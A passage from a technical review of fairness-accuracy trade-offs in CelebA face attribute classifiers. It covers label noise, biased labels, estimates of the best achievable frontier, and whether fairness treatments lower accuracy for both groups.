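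A developer should use the mix expected where the classifier will be deployed, which celebrity photographs are unlikely to match for most uses. Equal cells help check whether a classifier relies on the correlation between the target and the group, but they also give more influence to the smallest cells, which have larger chance errors.

### How reliable are the target labels?

All of these calculations take the target labels as correct. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked through examples of 26 CelebA attributes and sorted them into three categories:

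- **Inconsistently labelled (6):** straight hair, wavy hair, big lips, big nose, oval face and pale skin. They often disagreed with these labels and couldn't tell positive examples from negative ones.
- **Gender-dependent (6):** young, attractive, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, pointy nose and receding hairline. Annotators seem to have applied a different standard to men and women. In the examples for "young", men with the label look much older than women without it.
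- **Gender-independent (14):** smiling, eyeglasses, wearing a hat, earrings, grey hair, mouth open, high cheekbones and others. These can still be correlated with gender, as earrings are.

Of the three CelebA targets in Han and colleagues' benchmark, only smiling is gender-independent. Some later work uses only gender-independent attributes. *FineFACE* (2024), for example, uses 13 of the 14, leaving out earrings.

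The sorting was done by eye, so the audit by Wu and colleagues is a useful check. Their two annotators agreed on at least 95% of 1,000 images for only 12 of the 40 attributes.

| Target | Category in Ramaswamy and colleagues | Images on which annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 | Duplicate pairs with conflicting CelebA labels, out of 5,068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | gender-dependent | 377 | 482 |
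| Wavy hair | inconsistently labelled | 299 | 441 |
| Big nose | inconsistently labelled | 286 | 343 |
| Smiling | gender-independent | 141 | 196 |

The order supports the sorting for these four, but the audit contradicts it elsewhere. An attribute can be too vague to label consistently even when its standard doesn't obviously depend on gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues put high cheekbones in the gender-independent category, whose labels they considered reasonably consistent, but the annotators disagreed about them on 512 of the 1,000 images, so they agreed no more often than coin tosses would. They also disagreed about narrow eyes on 394 images.

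Even smiling is less clear-cut than its accuracy figures suggest. The annotators disagreed on 14% of images, which implies that each was wrong on nearly 8%, by the calculation used earlier for "young". The best network in Tang and colleagues' earlier comparison disagreed with CelebA's smiling labels on about 7% of images. With error rates this close to the annotators' own, a gain of a few tenths of a point may come from learning the annotators' habits.

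Agreement between new annotators doesn't guarantee that CelebA's original labels are right. Wu and colleagues audited the 12 most consistent attributes and found that error rates varied widely. Their abstract gives a maximum of about 40%, for images labelled as having a beard, but their detailed results show that 43% of "bald" labels and 57% of "goatee" labels were wrong. For "mouth slightly open", about 21% of the negative labels were wrong, compared with under 2% of the positive ones. Some labels counted as wrong may be correct, for example because the auditors saw cropped faces and could have missed a necklace visible in the full photograph.

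*SwordBench*'s counts suggest a similar problem with the "big lips" label, which is applied to 24% of the training images, 15% of the validation images and 33% of the test images. The validation and test sets each contain roughly a thousand celebrities, so chance probably doesn't explain why the rate doubles between them. Annotators may have applied the label differently to different batches. If so, a developer who chooses a threshold or λ on the validation images would be tuning the classifier to a different standard from the one used in the test.

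The attribute's category also affects how well a fairness method appears to work. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a generative network to produce 160,000 pairs of artificial faces, each designed to share the target attribute but differ in apparent gender, and added them to the training set to weaken the correlation between the two. The average equal opportunity gap fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points for gender-independent attributes and from 25.7 to 23.4 for gender-dependent ones, though the margins of error were 3 to 5 points. When they allowed the visual signs of the target to differ between men and women, the gap for gender-dependent attributes fell by another 4 points on the validation images, with no loss in average precision (a measure of how well the network ranks positive images above negative ones). The change made little difference for gender-independent attributes. These results fit the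 idea that gender-dependent labels mean something different for each group.

The strength of the correlation can decide which method looks better, so a benchmark's choice of targets could change the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared their method, which uses artificial faces, with one that trains a separate classifier for each group and combines them. For attributes with a low or moderate imbalance between men and women, the average equal opportunity gap was slightly smaller with artificial faces (6.0 points) than with separate classifiers (7.0 points). For strongly imbalanced attributes, it was much larger with artificial faces (23.9 points) than with separate classifiers (14.9 points).

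### When biased labels make fairness look expensive

Random and one-sided mistakes in the target labels have opposite effects on a curve. If annotators flip 10% of the labels at random in every cell, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, all measured differences in accuracy shrink by a fifth. A fairness penalty that lowers true accuracy by 5 points then appears to lower it by 4.

One-sided annotation errors can make a fair classifier look inaccurate. Suppose men in the invented population really have the target attribute as often as women do, so that 29 of the 42 men in every 100 images have it, but annotators recorded it for only 12.

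| Classifier (illustrative) | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the recorded labels | 40 points | 100% | 83% |
| Recognises everyone correctly | 0 points | 83% | 100% |

The 17-point accuracy loss that seemed to come from demographic parity now comes from the annotators' mistakes. The first classifier also has an equal opportunity gap of zero when measured against the recorded labels, although it misses 17 of the 29 men who are truly positive. A fairness measure that relies on biased labels can hide the bias, which is one reason to look at demographic parity as well.

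This is an extreme case, but experiments on other data show the same reversal. *ABCFair* (2024) uses school-performance records with both biased and unbiased labels, and trains all the networks on the biased ones. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so their ranking would mislead someone choosing a method from a published curve.

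Michael Wick, Jean-Baptiste Tristan and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2019 by adding increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and testing models on both the fair and the biased versions. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they argue that the trade-off is a false notion, but acknowledge that all the fairness methods failed under selection bias except a semi-supervised one, which learns partly from unlabelled data. Selection bias means that some kinds of people are missing from the data, while label bias means that people in the data have the wrong labels. *How to be fair?* finds that reweighting the training examples corrects selection bias but not label bias. Lower accuracy on the fair side of a curve could come from either, so it isn't evidence of label bias by itself.

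CelebA has no second set of trusted labels for its usual targets. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) gets around this by deliberately adding label bias of 20% and 40%, and reports that several existing methods for selecting training examples work well at low levels of bias but deteriorate at higher ones. This tests how methods respond to a known amount of bias, on top of whatever bias CelebA already contains. Han and colleagues recognise that accuracy is a problem when the labels are biased and report other performance measures alongside it, but those measures use the same labels, so they can't correct the bias either.

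Relabelling could settle the question for smiling. Wu and colleagues showed that relabelling is feasible by correcting the labels for "mouth slightly open", which required checking 60,858 images by hand, or 30% of the dataset. A network trained on the corrected labels was more accurate than any previously reported for that attribute.

There is no ground truth for correcting the "attractive" labels. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a description of the labellers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. Their labels conflict on less than 10% of the duplicate photographs, while Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 38% of images. The labels therefore record fairly consistently what a small group of young people found attractive, and a classifier's accuracy on this target measures its agreement with that group.

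### Eyeglasses, tans and pale skin

A penalty based on one attribute can change predictions for people who share other features. *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers Using Wasserstein-2 Regularization* (Risser, Vincenot and Loubes, 2019) trains a ResNet-18 to predict "attractive", with younger and older people as the groups. The method sorts each group's scores and penalises the squared difference between the groups at each rank. A second version does the same with the squared errors, which encourages similar error rates.

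They compared each test image's score under the second version with its score from an unpenalised network, and showed the three largest increases and the three largest decreases. The increases, of 0.33 to 0.48, were for people with eyeglasses and relatively dark tans. The decreases, of 0.57 to 0.61, were for women with very pale skin and no eyeglasses. Scores range from 0 to 1, so changes this large can reverse a confident prediction.

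CelebA's correlations may explain this. Risser and colleagues found that eyeglasses are 4.7 times as common among older people in the dataset as among younger people, and men twice as common, while pale skin is 1.8 times as common among younger people. Eyeglasses are also much easier for a network to detect than age. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested pairs of attributes against each other, eyeglasses were the easiest to learn, and "young" was harder than all but four. A network trained to treat older people differently may therefore respond partly to their glasses, which would also raise the scores of younger people who wear them.

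Six images are weak evidence for this mechanism, because they are the most extreme of about 20,000 and retraining a network without any penalty would also change some scores substantially. It would be much more informative to compare the average score changes for all the people with and without eyeglasses to the changes from retraining without the penalty. The experiment does show that a narrower age gap can come with large changes in individual scores, which the curve does not show.

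### How correcting for gender moves the age gap

CelebA's gender and age labels are correlated. *SwordBench* reports that 63% of the men are labelled young, which implies that about 88% of the women are. Men make up 34% of the younger group and 70% of the older one. Changing the predictions for men will therefore usually affect the age gap, but whether the gap widens or narrows depends on which men's predictions change.

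Suppose a developer narrows a gender gap by giving men more positive predictions, enough to raise their overall rate by 10 points. Using CelebA's group sizes, and assuming that younger people started with the higher rate, the effects are:

| Who gets the extra positive predictions (illustrative) | Younger people's rate | Older people's rate | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men of all ages equally | +3.4 points | +7.0 points | narrows by 3.6 |
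| Younger men only | +5.4 points | no change | widens by 5.4 |
| Older men only | no change | +19.0 points | narrows by 19.0 |

If older people had started with the higher rate, the same changes would narrow the age gap instead of widening it, at least until the younger group's rate passed theirs.

For "attractive", the second row may be closest to what happens. A network loses the least accuracy by changing its least certain predictions first, and those probably include more younger men than older ones. Park and He grouped CelebA's images by the attributes they share. Men in the group associated with youth, make-up and smiling had a 28% chance of being labelled attractive, compared with 10% for men in the group associated with grey hair, facial hair and extra weight. Closing the gender gap could therefore mean predicting "attractive" for more young men while leaving the predictions for older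 men unchanged.

In the same study, a single gender gap may conceal two opposite ones. Among youthful faces, 75% of women and 28% of men had the label, while among ageing faces, 6% of women and 10% of men did. The reversal is uncertain because the ageing group contains few women. If it is real, raising every man's score would narrow the gap among youthful faces and widen it among ageing ones.

A similar side effect can occur between targets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham adjusted the final layers of a network that predicted many CelebA attributes at once, and found that improving gender fairness for one attribute could make it worse for another. Giving each attribute its own final layer largely solved the problem, because the attributes no longer shared those weights. This wouldn't help with gender and age, since both gaps come from the same predictions for the same target.

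Correcting for both attributes together is more promising. Ramaswamy and colleagues also generated artificial faces with gender, age or both changed, and trained a smiling classifier on them. The average difference in false negative rates between the four gender-age groups was over a third smaller than with an earlier method that also covered both attributes, and the average difference in false positive rates was half as large. The simplest safeguard for a developer who corrects only for gender is to also calculate the age gap of every model on the curve. This needs no further training because CelebA already has both labels.

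## How close is a traced curve to the best achievable one?

A traced curve shows what training has achieved, but not how much better a classifier could do. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that training fairer models gives only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. An upper bound needs a separate estimate.

The data limit, called aleatoric discrimination, is the best accuracy any classifier could reach at a given fairness gap, even with unlimited data and computing power. The model shortfall, called epistemic discrimination, is how far below that limit a particular classifier lies. A better training method can reduce the shortfall, but only more informative inputs can raise the limit.

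To show this, they deleted entries at random from census income records, each with a probability of 10% for men and 10%, 50% or 70% for women. They filled the gaps with the most common value. As they deleted more of the women's entries, the estimated limit and the curve of a leading fairness method both fell. Dark or blurred photographs of one group could affect a face classifier in the same way.

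Part of the shortfall comes from having too little training data. Fallah and colleagues bound this part along the whole frontier for their simple linear models. They find that it affects the groups unequally, and they work out how best to divide a fixed number of samples between the groups.

### The best rule when the group is known

Suppose someone knew the true probability η that each photograph's target label is positive, given the image and the person's group. A positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − η and a negative one with probability η. Switching one person's prediction from negative to positive therefore changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η.

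The switch also changes the demographic parity gap. Suppose women get more positive predictions than men. Among N people, one more positive prediction for a woman widens the gap by 1 / (N × women's share), and one more for a man narrows it by 1 / (N × men's share). The total to minimise is the error rate plus λ times the gap. A positive prediction for a woman lowers that total only if

(1 − 2η) + λ / (women's share) < 0

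Solving for η, and doing the same for men with the sign of the λ term reversed, gives the best rule:

women: predict positive if η > 1/2 + λ / (2 × women's share)

men: predict positive if η > 1/2 − λ / (2 × men's share)

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that the most accurate classifier for any limit on the gap has this form. One corollary leaves out the 2 in the denominator, but the general equation behind it has the 2. FairBayes uses the same thresholds, with λ written as s in the earlier example.

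For equal opportunity, the effect of a positive prediction on the gap depends on η, the probability that the person is truly positive, so η also appears in the λ term. The threshold becomes 1 / (2 − λ/p) for women and 1 / (2 + λ/q) for men, where p is the share of all images that show truly positive women and q is the share that show truly positive men. With p = 40%, q = 12% and λ = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.53 for women and 0.41 for men.

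### Why this frontier has no dents

This example uses 500 women and 500 men with invented probabilities η. Among the women, 200 have an η of 0.95, 50 have 0.62, 50 have 0.54 and 200 have 0.05. Among the men, 100 have 0.95, 50 have 0.42, 50 have 0.34 and 300 have 0.05. Because the groups are the same size, the thresholds are 0.5 + λ for women and 0.5 − λ for men.

| λ rises past (illustrative) | Labels that change | Gap | Accuracy | Accuracy lost per point of gap |
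|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 40 points | 88.0% | – |
| 0.04 | women at 0.54 become negative | 30 points | 87.6% | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | men at 0.42 become positive | 20 points | 86.8% | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | women at 0.62 become negative | 10 points | 85.6% | 0.12 |
| 0.16 | men at 0.34 become positive | 0 points | 84.0% | 0.16 |

The rule first changes the labels that lose the least accuracy per point of gap removed, so removing each further point loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. A plot of error against the gap is therefore convex and gets steeper as the gap approaches zero. Zeng and colleagues prove this convexity for demographic parity, equal opportunity and any other gap that is a weighted sum of the classifier's predictions. Minimising a weighted sum of error and gap can then reach every part of the frontier, unlike in the earlier example with only three models. In the table,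 a gap of 25 points would require switching a random half of the men at 0.42. With finely graded probabilities, the thresholds would give such gaps without randomness.

The accuracy lost per point of gap closed also has a maximum, equal to the smaller group's share. When λ reaches that share, the smaller group's threshold has reached 0 or 1, and the gap has closed or reversed. In CelebA, which is 42% men, the best rule never loses more than 0.42 points of accuracy per point of gap closed. A perfect classifier loses accuracy at this maximum rate from the start, so the ceiling calculated from the labels alone is a straight line.

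Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that group thresholds remain optimal over all decision rules for a much wider range of fairness measures. For some of these measures, though not demographic parity, the best rule accepts people below a threshold and rejects those above it. They also show that the frontier depends on the population and the chosen measures, whatever the training method, and that it can be calculated from just the distribution of η within each group.

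The limit might be lower for a network that does not receive the group label, because it can't always apply the right threshold. For gender on face photographs the difference is probably small, since networks can infer gender from the image, as Lohaus and colleagues showed. The main obstacle is that nobody knows η. A network's score only estimates it, so applying the best thresholds to those scores gives another lower bound.

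### A limit from the labels and a limit from the images

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) defines two limits for image classifiers. The label-space limit is the best an oracle could do given everyone's target label and group. The data-space limit is the best a classifier could do from the images. The oracle has more information, so the label-space curve is never below the data-space curve.

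Together, the curves divide the plot of accuracy against the gap into three regions:

- **Possible:** below the data-space curve, where a classifier trained on the given data can go.
- **Possible with extra data:** between the two curves.
- **Impossible:** above the label-space curve, where the labels rule out any classifier.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space curve is flat at 100% accuracy, because an oracle that predicts every label correctly has no gap. For demographic parity with two groups, the formula for the accuracy lost to the base-rate gap gives the exact curve.

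The data-space curve is harder, and Dehdashtian and colleagues built U-FaTE to estimate it. The procedure alternates between two parts of a network:

1. A feature extractor, made from the first two blocks of a ResNet-18, turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. With the extractor frozen, a solver calculates the encoder, a function that compresses those numbers into a representation Z. It maximises (1 − λ) × (dependence of Z on the target) − λ × (dependence of Z on the group). The solution comes from an eigenvalue equation, so this step needs no gradient descent.
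3. With the encoder frozen, gradient descent improves the feature extractor on the same objective.
4. After many rounds, a small classifier learns to predict the target from Z.
5. The whole process runs again for other values of λ between 0 and 1.

For equal opportunity, step 2 measures dependence on the group only among images with a positive label. For equalized odds, it measures this dependence separately for each label. Z is a single number when the target is yes-or-no. Dehdashtian and colleagues ran each setting with five random seeds. To estimate the label-space curve, they used the same procedure with the labels as inputs, and included the images to keep training stable.

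### What U-FaTE found on faces

On CelebA, the target was "high cheekbones" and the groups were young women, young men, older women and older men. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, accuracy on the data-space curve was about 80% where large gaps between groups were allowed and about 60% where the gap had to be small. This was about 20 points below the label-space curve in the first case and about 40 points below it in the second.

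This drop is too large to be the true limit, at least for classifiers that may use group membership. The largest plotted equal opportunity gap is about 12 points. Starting from the classifier with that gap, one could equalize the true positive rates by randomly changing some positive predictions to negative in every group except the one with the lowest rate. This would misclassify at most 12 more of every 100 truly positive images. If half the images are positive, accuracy would fall by at most 6 points. The U-FaTE curve fell by about 20, so its fair end is probably well below the best achievable accuracy.

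Some of the region between the curves, labelled "possible with extra data", is probably unachievable when the target is high cheekbones. Annotators agree poorly about this attribute, so a classifier with 100% accuracy would have to reproduce many arbitrary choices, and more photographs would not make those choices predictable.

On FairFace, with sex as the target and seven races as the groups, Dehdashtian and colleagues found that the gap could shrink without a loss of accuracy. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the gap.

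| Gap measured | Most accurate existing method | Data-space estimate | Label-space estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 93.4%, 1.3 points | 96.2%, 0.3 points | 100%, 0 points |
| Equalized odds | 93.4%, 2.1 points | 97.9%, 1.1 points | 100%, 0 points |
| Demographic parity | 93.3%, 5.8 points | 94.4%, 3.1 points | 100%, 3.1 points |

If there is no trade-off, the best accuracy should be the same in all three rows of the data-space column, because the most accurate classifier doesn't depend on which gap is measured. But the estimates differ by up to 3.5 points. That is more than the distance between the existing methods and the data-space estimate in two of the three rows, so the table can't reliably show how much those methods could still improve. The paper's formulas also compare only two groups, so it is unclear how the gaps for four and seven groups were calculated.

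### A thousand pretrained models

Dehdashtian and colleagues then compared the curves with models that others had trained. More than 100 were zero-shot CLIP models, which match a photograph to a written description without training on the task. More than 900 were image networks trained with labels, whose features they froze and fed to a logistic classifier.

The CLIP models did badly on CelebA, perhaps because few internet captions mention facial features such as cheekbones. On FairFace they recognised sex accurately, and the more accurate models tended to have larger gaps. Models trained on the CommonPool image collection had smaller gaps but lower accuracy. The smaller gaps may be weak evidence of the collection's quality, since a classifier that is closer to guessing also tends to treat groups alike.

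For the label-trained networks on CelebA, the authors report a strong positive correlation between accuracy and the gaps for equal opportunity and equalized odds. A larger gap means less fairness, so the more accurate networks tended to be less fair, and the authors are wrong to conclude that "models with better accuracy are also more fair". Their other figures confirm the error, since the most accurate networks met the data-space curve at its unfair end, with gaps above 11 points on both measures and above 20 points on demographic parity. The claim may be right on FairFace, where they describe the networks trained on two image collections as both more accurate and fairer than the rest.

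A few label-trained networks did better on FairFace than the data-space curve, which is supposed to be a limit. Dehdashtian and colleagues say that the curve applies to models trained on the same data, and that these networks were trained on much larger collections. However, their formal definition bases the limit on how much information the images contain about the labels, which additional training images do not change. A simpler explanation is that the estimate was too low. U-FaTE used a small feature extractor, and Dehdashtian and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to be optimal and that its curves are likely to be suboptimal.

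The estimate could also be too high in places. The paper says it used all the available samples, without separating training from test images, so that the curve would include the accuracy normally lost on new images. But a network can memorise the images it trains on, which would make the curve look better than any classifier could achieve on new ones. The test images may have been left out, because the supplement lists 182,637 training images for CelebA, exactly the number in the training and validation sets combined. Since one possible error pushes the curve down and another pushes it up, the curve is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound.

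### Ceilings built from error rates

Researchers can compute an upper bound on accuracy without training fair networks. For two groups, accuracy and all three gaps depend only on each group's true positive rate and true negative rate. A computer can quickly find the four rates that give the highest accuracy under any limit on the gap. The hard part is excluding combinations of rates that no classifier could produce from the available inputs.

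Wang and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly finds the best rates and adds the condition they violate most. The conditions come from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is at least as useful as another. On census incomes and the COMPAS reoffending records, two existing fairness methods came very close to the resulting ceiling when the researchers trained and tested them on the same full dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods have little left to gain on such tabular data.

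They have not tested this method on photographs, and it would be hard to transfer because it needs the probability of each combination of label and group for every input. In a table, many people can share the same entries, so counting may give a usable estimate. Every photograph is different, so counting would put each probability at 0 or 1, and the ceiling would rise to the label-space limit. A network could estimate the probabilities instead, but the ceiling would then be only as reliable as those estimates.

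*Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) makes this objection to Wang and colleagues. It also criticises U-FaTE for its suboptimal curve, and an older frontier, FACT, for considering only the rates obtainable by randomly flipping a trained network's predictions. In its experiments, several methods' curves exceeded FACT's supposed limit.

Chai and colleagues' own frontier applies to one type of network, such as a ResNet-50. It allows any four rates as long as overall accuracy doesn't exceed that of the ordinary network, and accuracy within each group doesn't exceed the best achieved by ordinary training on either everyone or that group alone. For equalized odds, the frontier was almost flat, which they interpret as evidence that this kind of fairness doesn't inherently reduce accuracy.

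The flat line may only show that the conditions are too weak. Suppose photographs are so blurred that they reveal a person's gender and nothing else, and that 68% of women and 28% of men are positive. Women are 58% of the images. Ordinary training would mark every woman positive and every man negative:

| Illustrative | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy | Overall accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
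| Ordinary network | 68% | 72% | 70% | 100 points |
| Frontier of Chai and colleagues | 68% | 72% | 70% | 0 points |
| Best classifier with no gap | 68% | 28% | 51% | 0 points |

The second row is allowed because a true positive rate of 64.8% and a true negative rate of 74.8% in both groups would give those accuracies. No classifier could achieve those rates, because nothing in the photographs distinguishes positive women from negative ones. With no gap allowed, the best classifier marks everyone positive. The frontier is flat and 19 points too high.

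Wang and colleagues had raised the same problem with an earlier frontier based on error rates. Without its check on what classifiers can produce, their own algorithm returned almost 100% accuracy at every gap.

The frontier could also be slightly too low, because ordinary training may not give the highest accuracy, as the You Only Debias Once results on CelebA hinted.

### Retraining the last layer

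Chai and colleagues also propose a training method, and its results are more useful than the frontier because they come from real classifiers. They freeze an ordinary network, compress its features to two numbers per image and retrain only the final linear layer. That layer uses the same weights for everyone but a separate bias (a constant added to the score) for each group, so the two biases act like group thresholds. A gap computed from thresholded scores gives zero gradients, so they fit a bell-shaped distribution to the points in each cell and calculate the error rates from those distributions.

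They tested it on CelebA with a ResNet-50, using "attractive" as the target and men and women as the groups. The table shows the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, whereas the paper uses their sum.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.7% | 13.2 points |
| FACT, random flipping | 80.9% | 6.1 points |
| G-STAR, group thresholds | 80.8% | 2.7 points |
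| SELF, last layer retrained on selected images | 81.7% | 2.1 points |
| Chai and colleagues | 81.5% | 1.5 points |

The best achievable accuracy on this task is therefore at least about 81.5% at a gap of 1.5 points. The ranking of the last two rows is much less certain, because each figure comes from three runs and accuracy varies by about a point between runs. Chai and colleagues also estimate that their method would lose 2.9 points of accuracy on CelebA at a gap of exactly zero, using a simplified model in which all four cells have bell-shaped scores of equal width. Their flat frontier implies a loss close to zero, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method falls short by nearly 3 points or the frontier is that much too high.

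The demographic parity results on the same task look doubtful. The ordinary network's reported gap is 18.6 points, less than half the base-rate gap of about 40 points. After retraining, the network reaches 81.2% accuracy at a gap of 2.9 points. The labels limit even a perfect classifier to about 84% at that gap, so the retrained network would be within 3 points of a perfect classifier, while the ordinary one is 17 points short of one. That is possible, but another group should reproduce the result before anyone uses it as a benchmark.

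### Estimating the limit from soft labels

The newest estimator, from November 2026, uses neither images nor a trained network. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start from a list that gives each image's group and its soft label, the probability that the target is positive. If 40 of 50 annotators say a person is smiling, for example, the soft label is 0.8. These probabilities take the place of η in the best rule:

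1. Divide the list into two parts at random.
2. Use one part to estimate the group shares, and calculate both thresholds for a chosen λ.
3. Apply the thresholds to the other part. A positive prediction for an image with soft label c adds an expected error of 1 − c, and a negative one adds c.
4. Record the average error and the gap, then try a λ halfway through the remaining range, and repeat until the gap is small enough.

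The accuracies in the example of 500 women and 500 men came from the same calculation, which uses only the probabilities and the groups. For demographic parity, Sharma and colleagues search λ from 0 to the larger group's share. They could stop at the smaller group's share, because the gap has closed or reversed by then.

With enough data, the estimated error and gap at any fixed λ provably approach the true values, provided that the soft labels are exact, the groups are known and the probabilities don't pile up on single values. The guarantee is conservative, and requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second part alone to be 95% sure that the estimated error is within one percentage point of the true value. That is more than four times the number of images in CelebA. Estimating the thresholds also takes more data as λ grows, so the fair end of the curve is the hardest to estimate accurately.

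Sharma and colleagues ran their image experiment on CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 human labels to each test image in a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The dataset has no demographic groups, so they created stand-in groups by splitting the ten classes in two ways, such as animals against objects, and using one split as the target and the other as the group. The estimated curve had lower error than those of OxonFair, *fairret* and a third fairness method, as a true limit should. Another estimator, MIFPO, often gave even lower errors, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to its optimising a different bound.

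They note that no standard fairness dataset has soft labels, and each way of obtaining them for faces has a problem. CelebA's published labels are all 0 or 1, so using them directly would only reproduce the label-space limit. Asking a few new annotators would make the limit look too high. For example, Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones on 512 of 1,000 images. Averaging their answers would give those images a soft label of 0.5 and the rest a label of 0 or 1, for an estimated best accuracy of 74%. If every answer had been a coin toss, the correct figure would be 50%. New annotators may also apply a different standard from CelebA's, in which case the estimate would describe a different task.

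A network's scores can also serve as soft labels, much as Sharma and colleagues used the scores of a logistic regression on census incomes. An overconfident network makes the estimated limit too optimistic. If all its scores were 0.99 or 0.01, the estimated limit on accuracy would be 99%, no matter how often the network was wrong.

### Putting bounds on a face classifier

| Estimate | Main assumption | Likely error on face photographs |
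|---|---|---|
| Label-space limit | the labels are correct | too high, because it ignores what the images show |
| U-FaTE's data-space limit | training finds the best network | too low if training falls short, too high if the network memorises images |
| Wang and colleagues | the probability of each label and group is known for every image | depends on the network that supplies the probabilities |
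| Chai and colleagues | ordinary training gives the best accuracy in each group | too high, especially for equalized odds |
| Sharma and colleagues | soft labels are exact and groups are known | too high with few annotators or an overconfident network |

None of these gives a tight and trustworthy limit for CelebA, but for demographic parity, a traced curve and the label-space limit give lower and upper bounds on the best achievable accuracy. When predicting smiling, Tang and colleagues' FairNVT reached 93.1% accuracy with a gap of 9.1 points between the predicted smiling rates for men and women. In the labels, the gap is about 14 points, and men make up 42% of the images, so even a perfect classifier would lose about 0.42 × (14 − 9.1), or 2 points, of accuracy to reduce the gap to 9.1. The best achievable accuracy at that gap is between about 93% and 98%. Much of this 5-point range may be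 due to noise in the smiling labels, which no fairness method could recover.

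## Does moving along the curve help the worse-served group?

A point further along the curve has a smaller gap between men and women, but neither group is necessarily better off there. The gap can narrow because the worse-served group improves, or because both groups get worse and the better-served group declines more.

### Two ways to close the same gap

Suppose a smile classifier is tested on 500 women and 500 men, and half of each group is smiling. Two treatments, V and W, each cut its equal opportunity gap from 12 points to 4.

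| Model (illustrative) | True positive rate, women / men | False positive rate, women / men | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 92% / 80% | 6% / 8% | 12 points | 89.5% |
| V | 92% / 88% | 12% / 14% | 4 points | 88.5% |
| W | 82% / 78% | 2% / 4% | 4 points | 88.5% |

V finds more of the smiling men but raises more false alarms. W misses more smiling people in both groups but makes up the lost accuracy by raising fewer false alarms. V and W are the same point on a plot of accuracy against the gap, and they have the same accuracy within each group, 90% for women and 87% for men.

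In law and philosophy, levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. W goes further because its true positive rate also falls for men.

There is one case where the plot does contain the answer. If the gap is the difference between two groups' accuracies, then

less accurate group's accuracy = overall accuracy − (other group's share × gap)

A reader who knows the group sizes can calculate both groups' accuracies from any point on such a curve. No similar formula exists for the equal opportunity gap.

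### Seven treatments on CelebA

Zietlow and colleagues looked for levelling down in face classifiers. They first varied λ, the weight on a penalty for the equal opportunity gap between men and women. As the gap shrank, overall accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy of the less accurate group.

They then compared each of seven published treatments with an untreated network built from the same code. Most of the networks were pretrained ResNet50s, and each classifier trained for about 18 passes through CelebA, or three million images. The table gives each treatment's change from its own baseline in percentage points, averaged over 13 of the target attributes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had called gender-independent.

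| Treatment | More accurate group | Less accurate group | Lower true positive rate | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training images | −0.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-discriminative (predicts target and gender jointly) | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Domain-independent (a final classifier for each gender) | −0.6 | −0.6 | +9.0 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial removal of gender | −0.5 | −1.4 | −16.4 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
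| Artificial faces of Ramaswamy and colleagues | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.0 | −2.3 | −9.0 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup (a penalty on blends of images from the two groups) | −3.4 | −5.1 | −28.7 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

All seven treatments lowered the accuracy of the less accurate group, and none meaningfully improved the other group's. This is good evidence against the idea that they transfer accuracy from one group to the other. The penalty, the most relevant row for reading a λ sweep, removed more than two-thirds of the gap, but the true positive rates fell from 74% and 61% to 56% and 52%.

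The abstract also says that the better-served group lost more, but in the table the worse-served group lost more accuracy under five of the seven treatments. The general finding also depends on the measure, because reweighting and the domain-independent network raised the lower of the two groups' true positive rates. The domain-independent network raised both groups' rates, so someone who mainly cares about finding true positives could reasonably prefer it to its baseline.

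### A larger comparison in 2026

Tan and colleagues compared 13 treatments with an ordinary network on seven image datasets. They tried 100 to 200 settings for each treatment on each dataset. They also tuned the ordinary network carefully, which matters because a poorly tuned baseline makes any treatment look helpful.

For wavy hair on CelebA, the ordinary network's accuracy was 83.8% for the worse-served gender and 90.5% for the other. Ten of the 13 treatments lowered both figures, though several of the losses were within the variation between runs. A penalty on the gap cut the equalized odds gap from 18 points to 6, but lowered the two accuracies to 83.2% and 89.1%. Zietlow and colleagues also found losses, but much larger ones.

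One treatment could not run on one dataset, which leaves 90 comparisons. The medical datasets use AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive images above negative ones, instead of accuracy.

| Result on the test images | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
| Both groups did better | 29 |
| Only the better-served group gained | 13 |
| Only the worse-served group gained | 9 |

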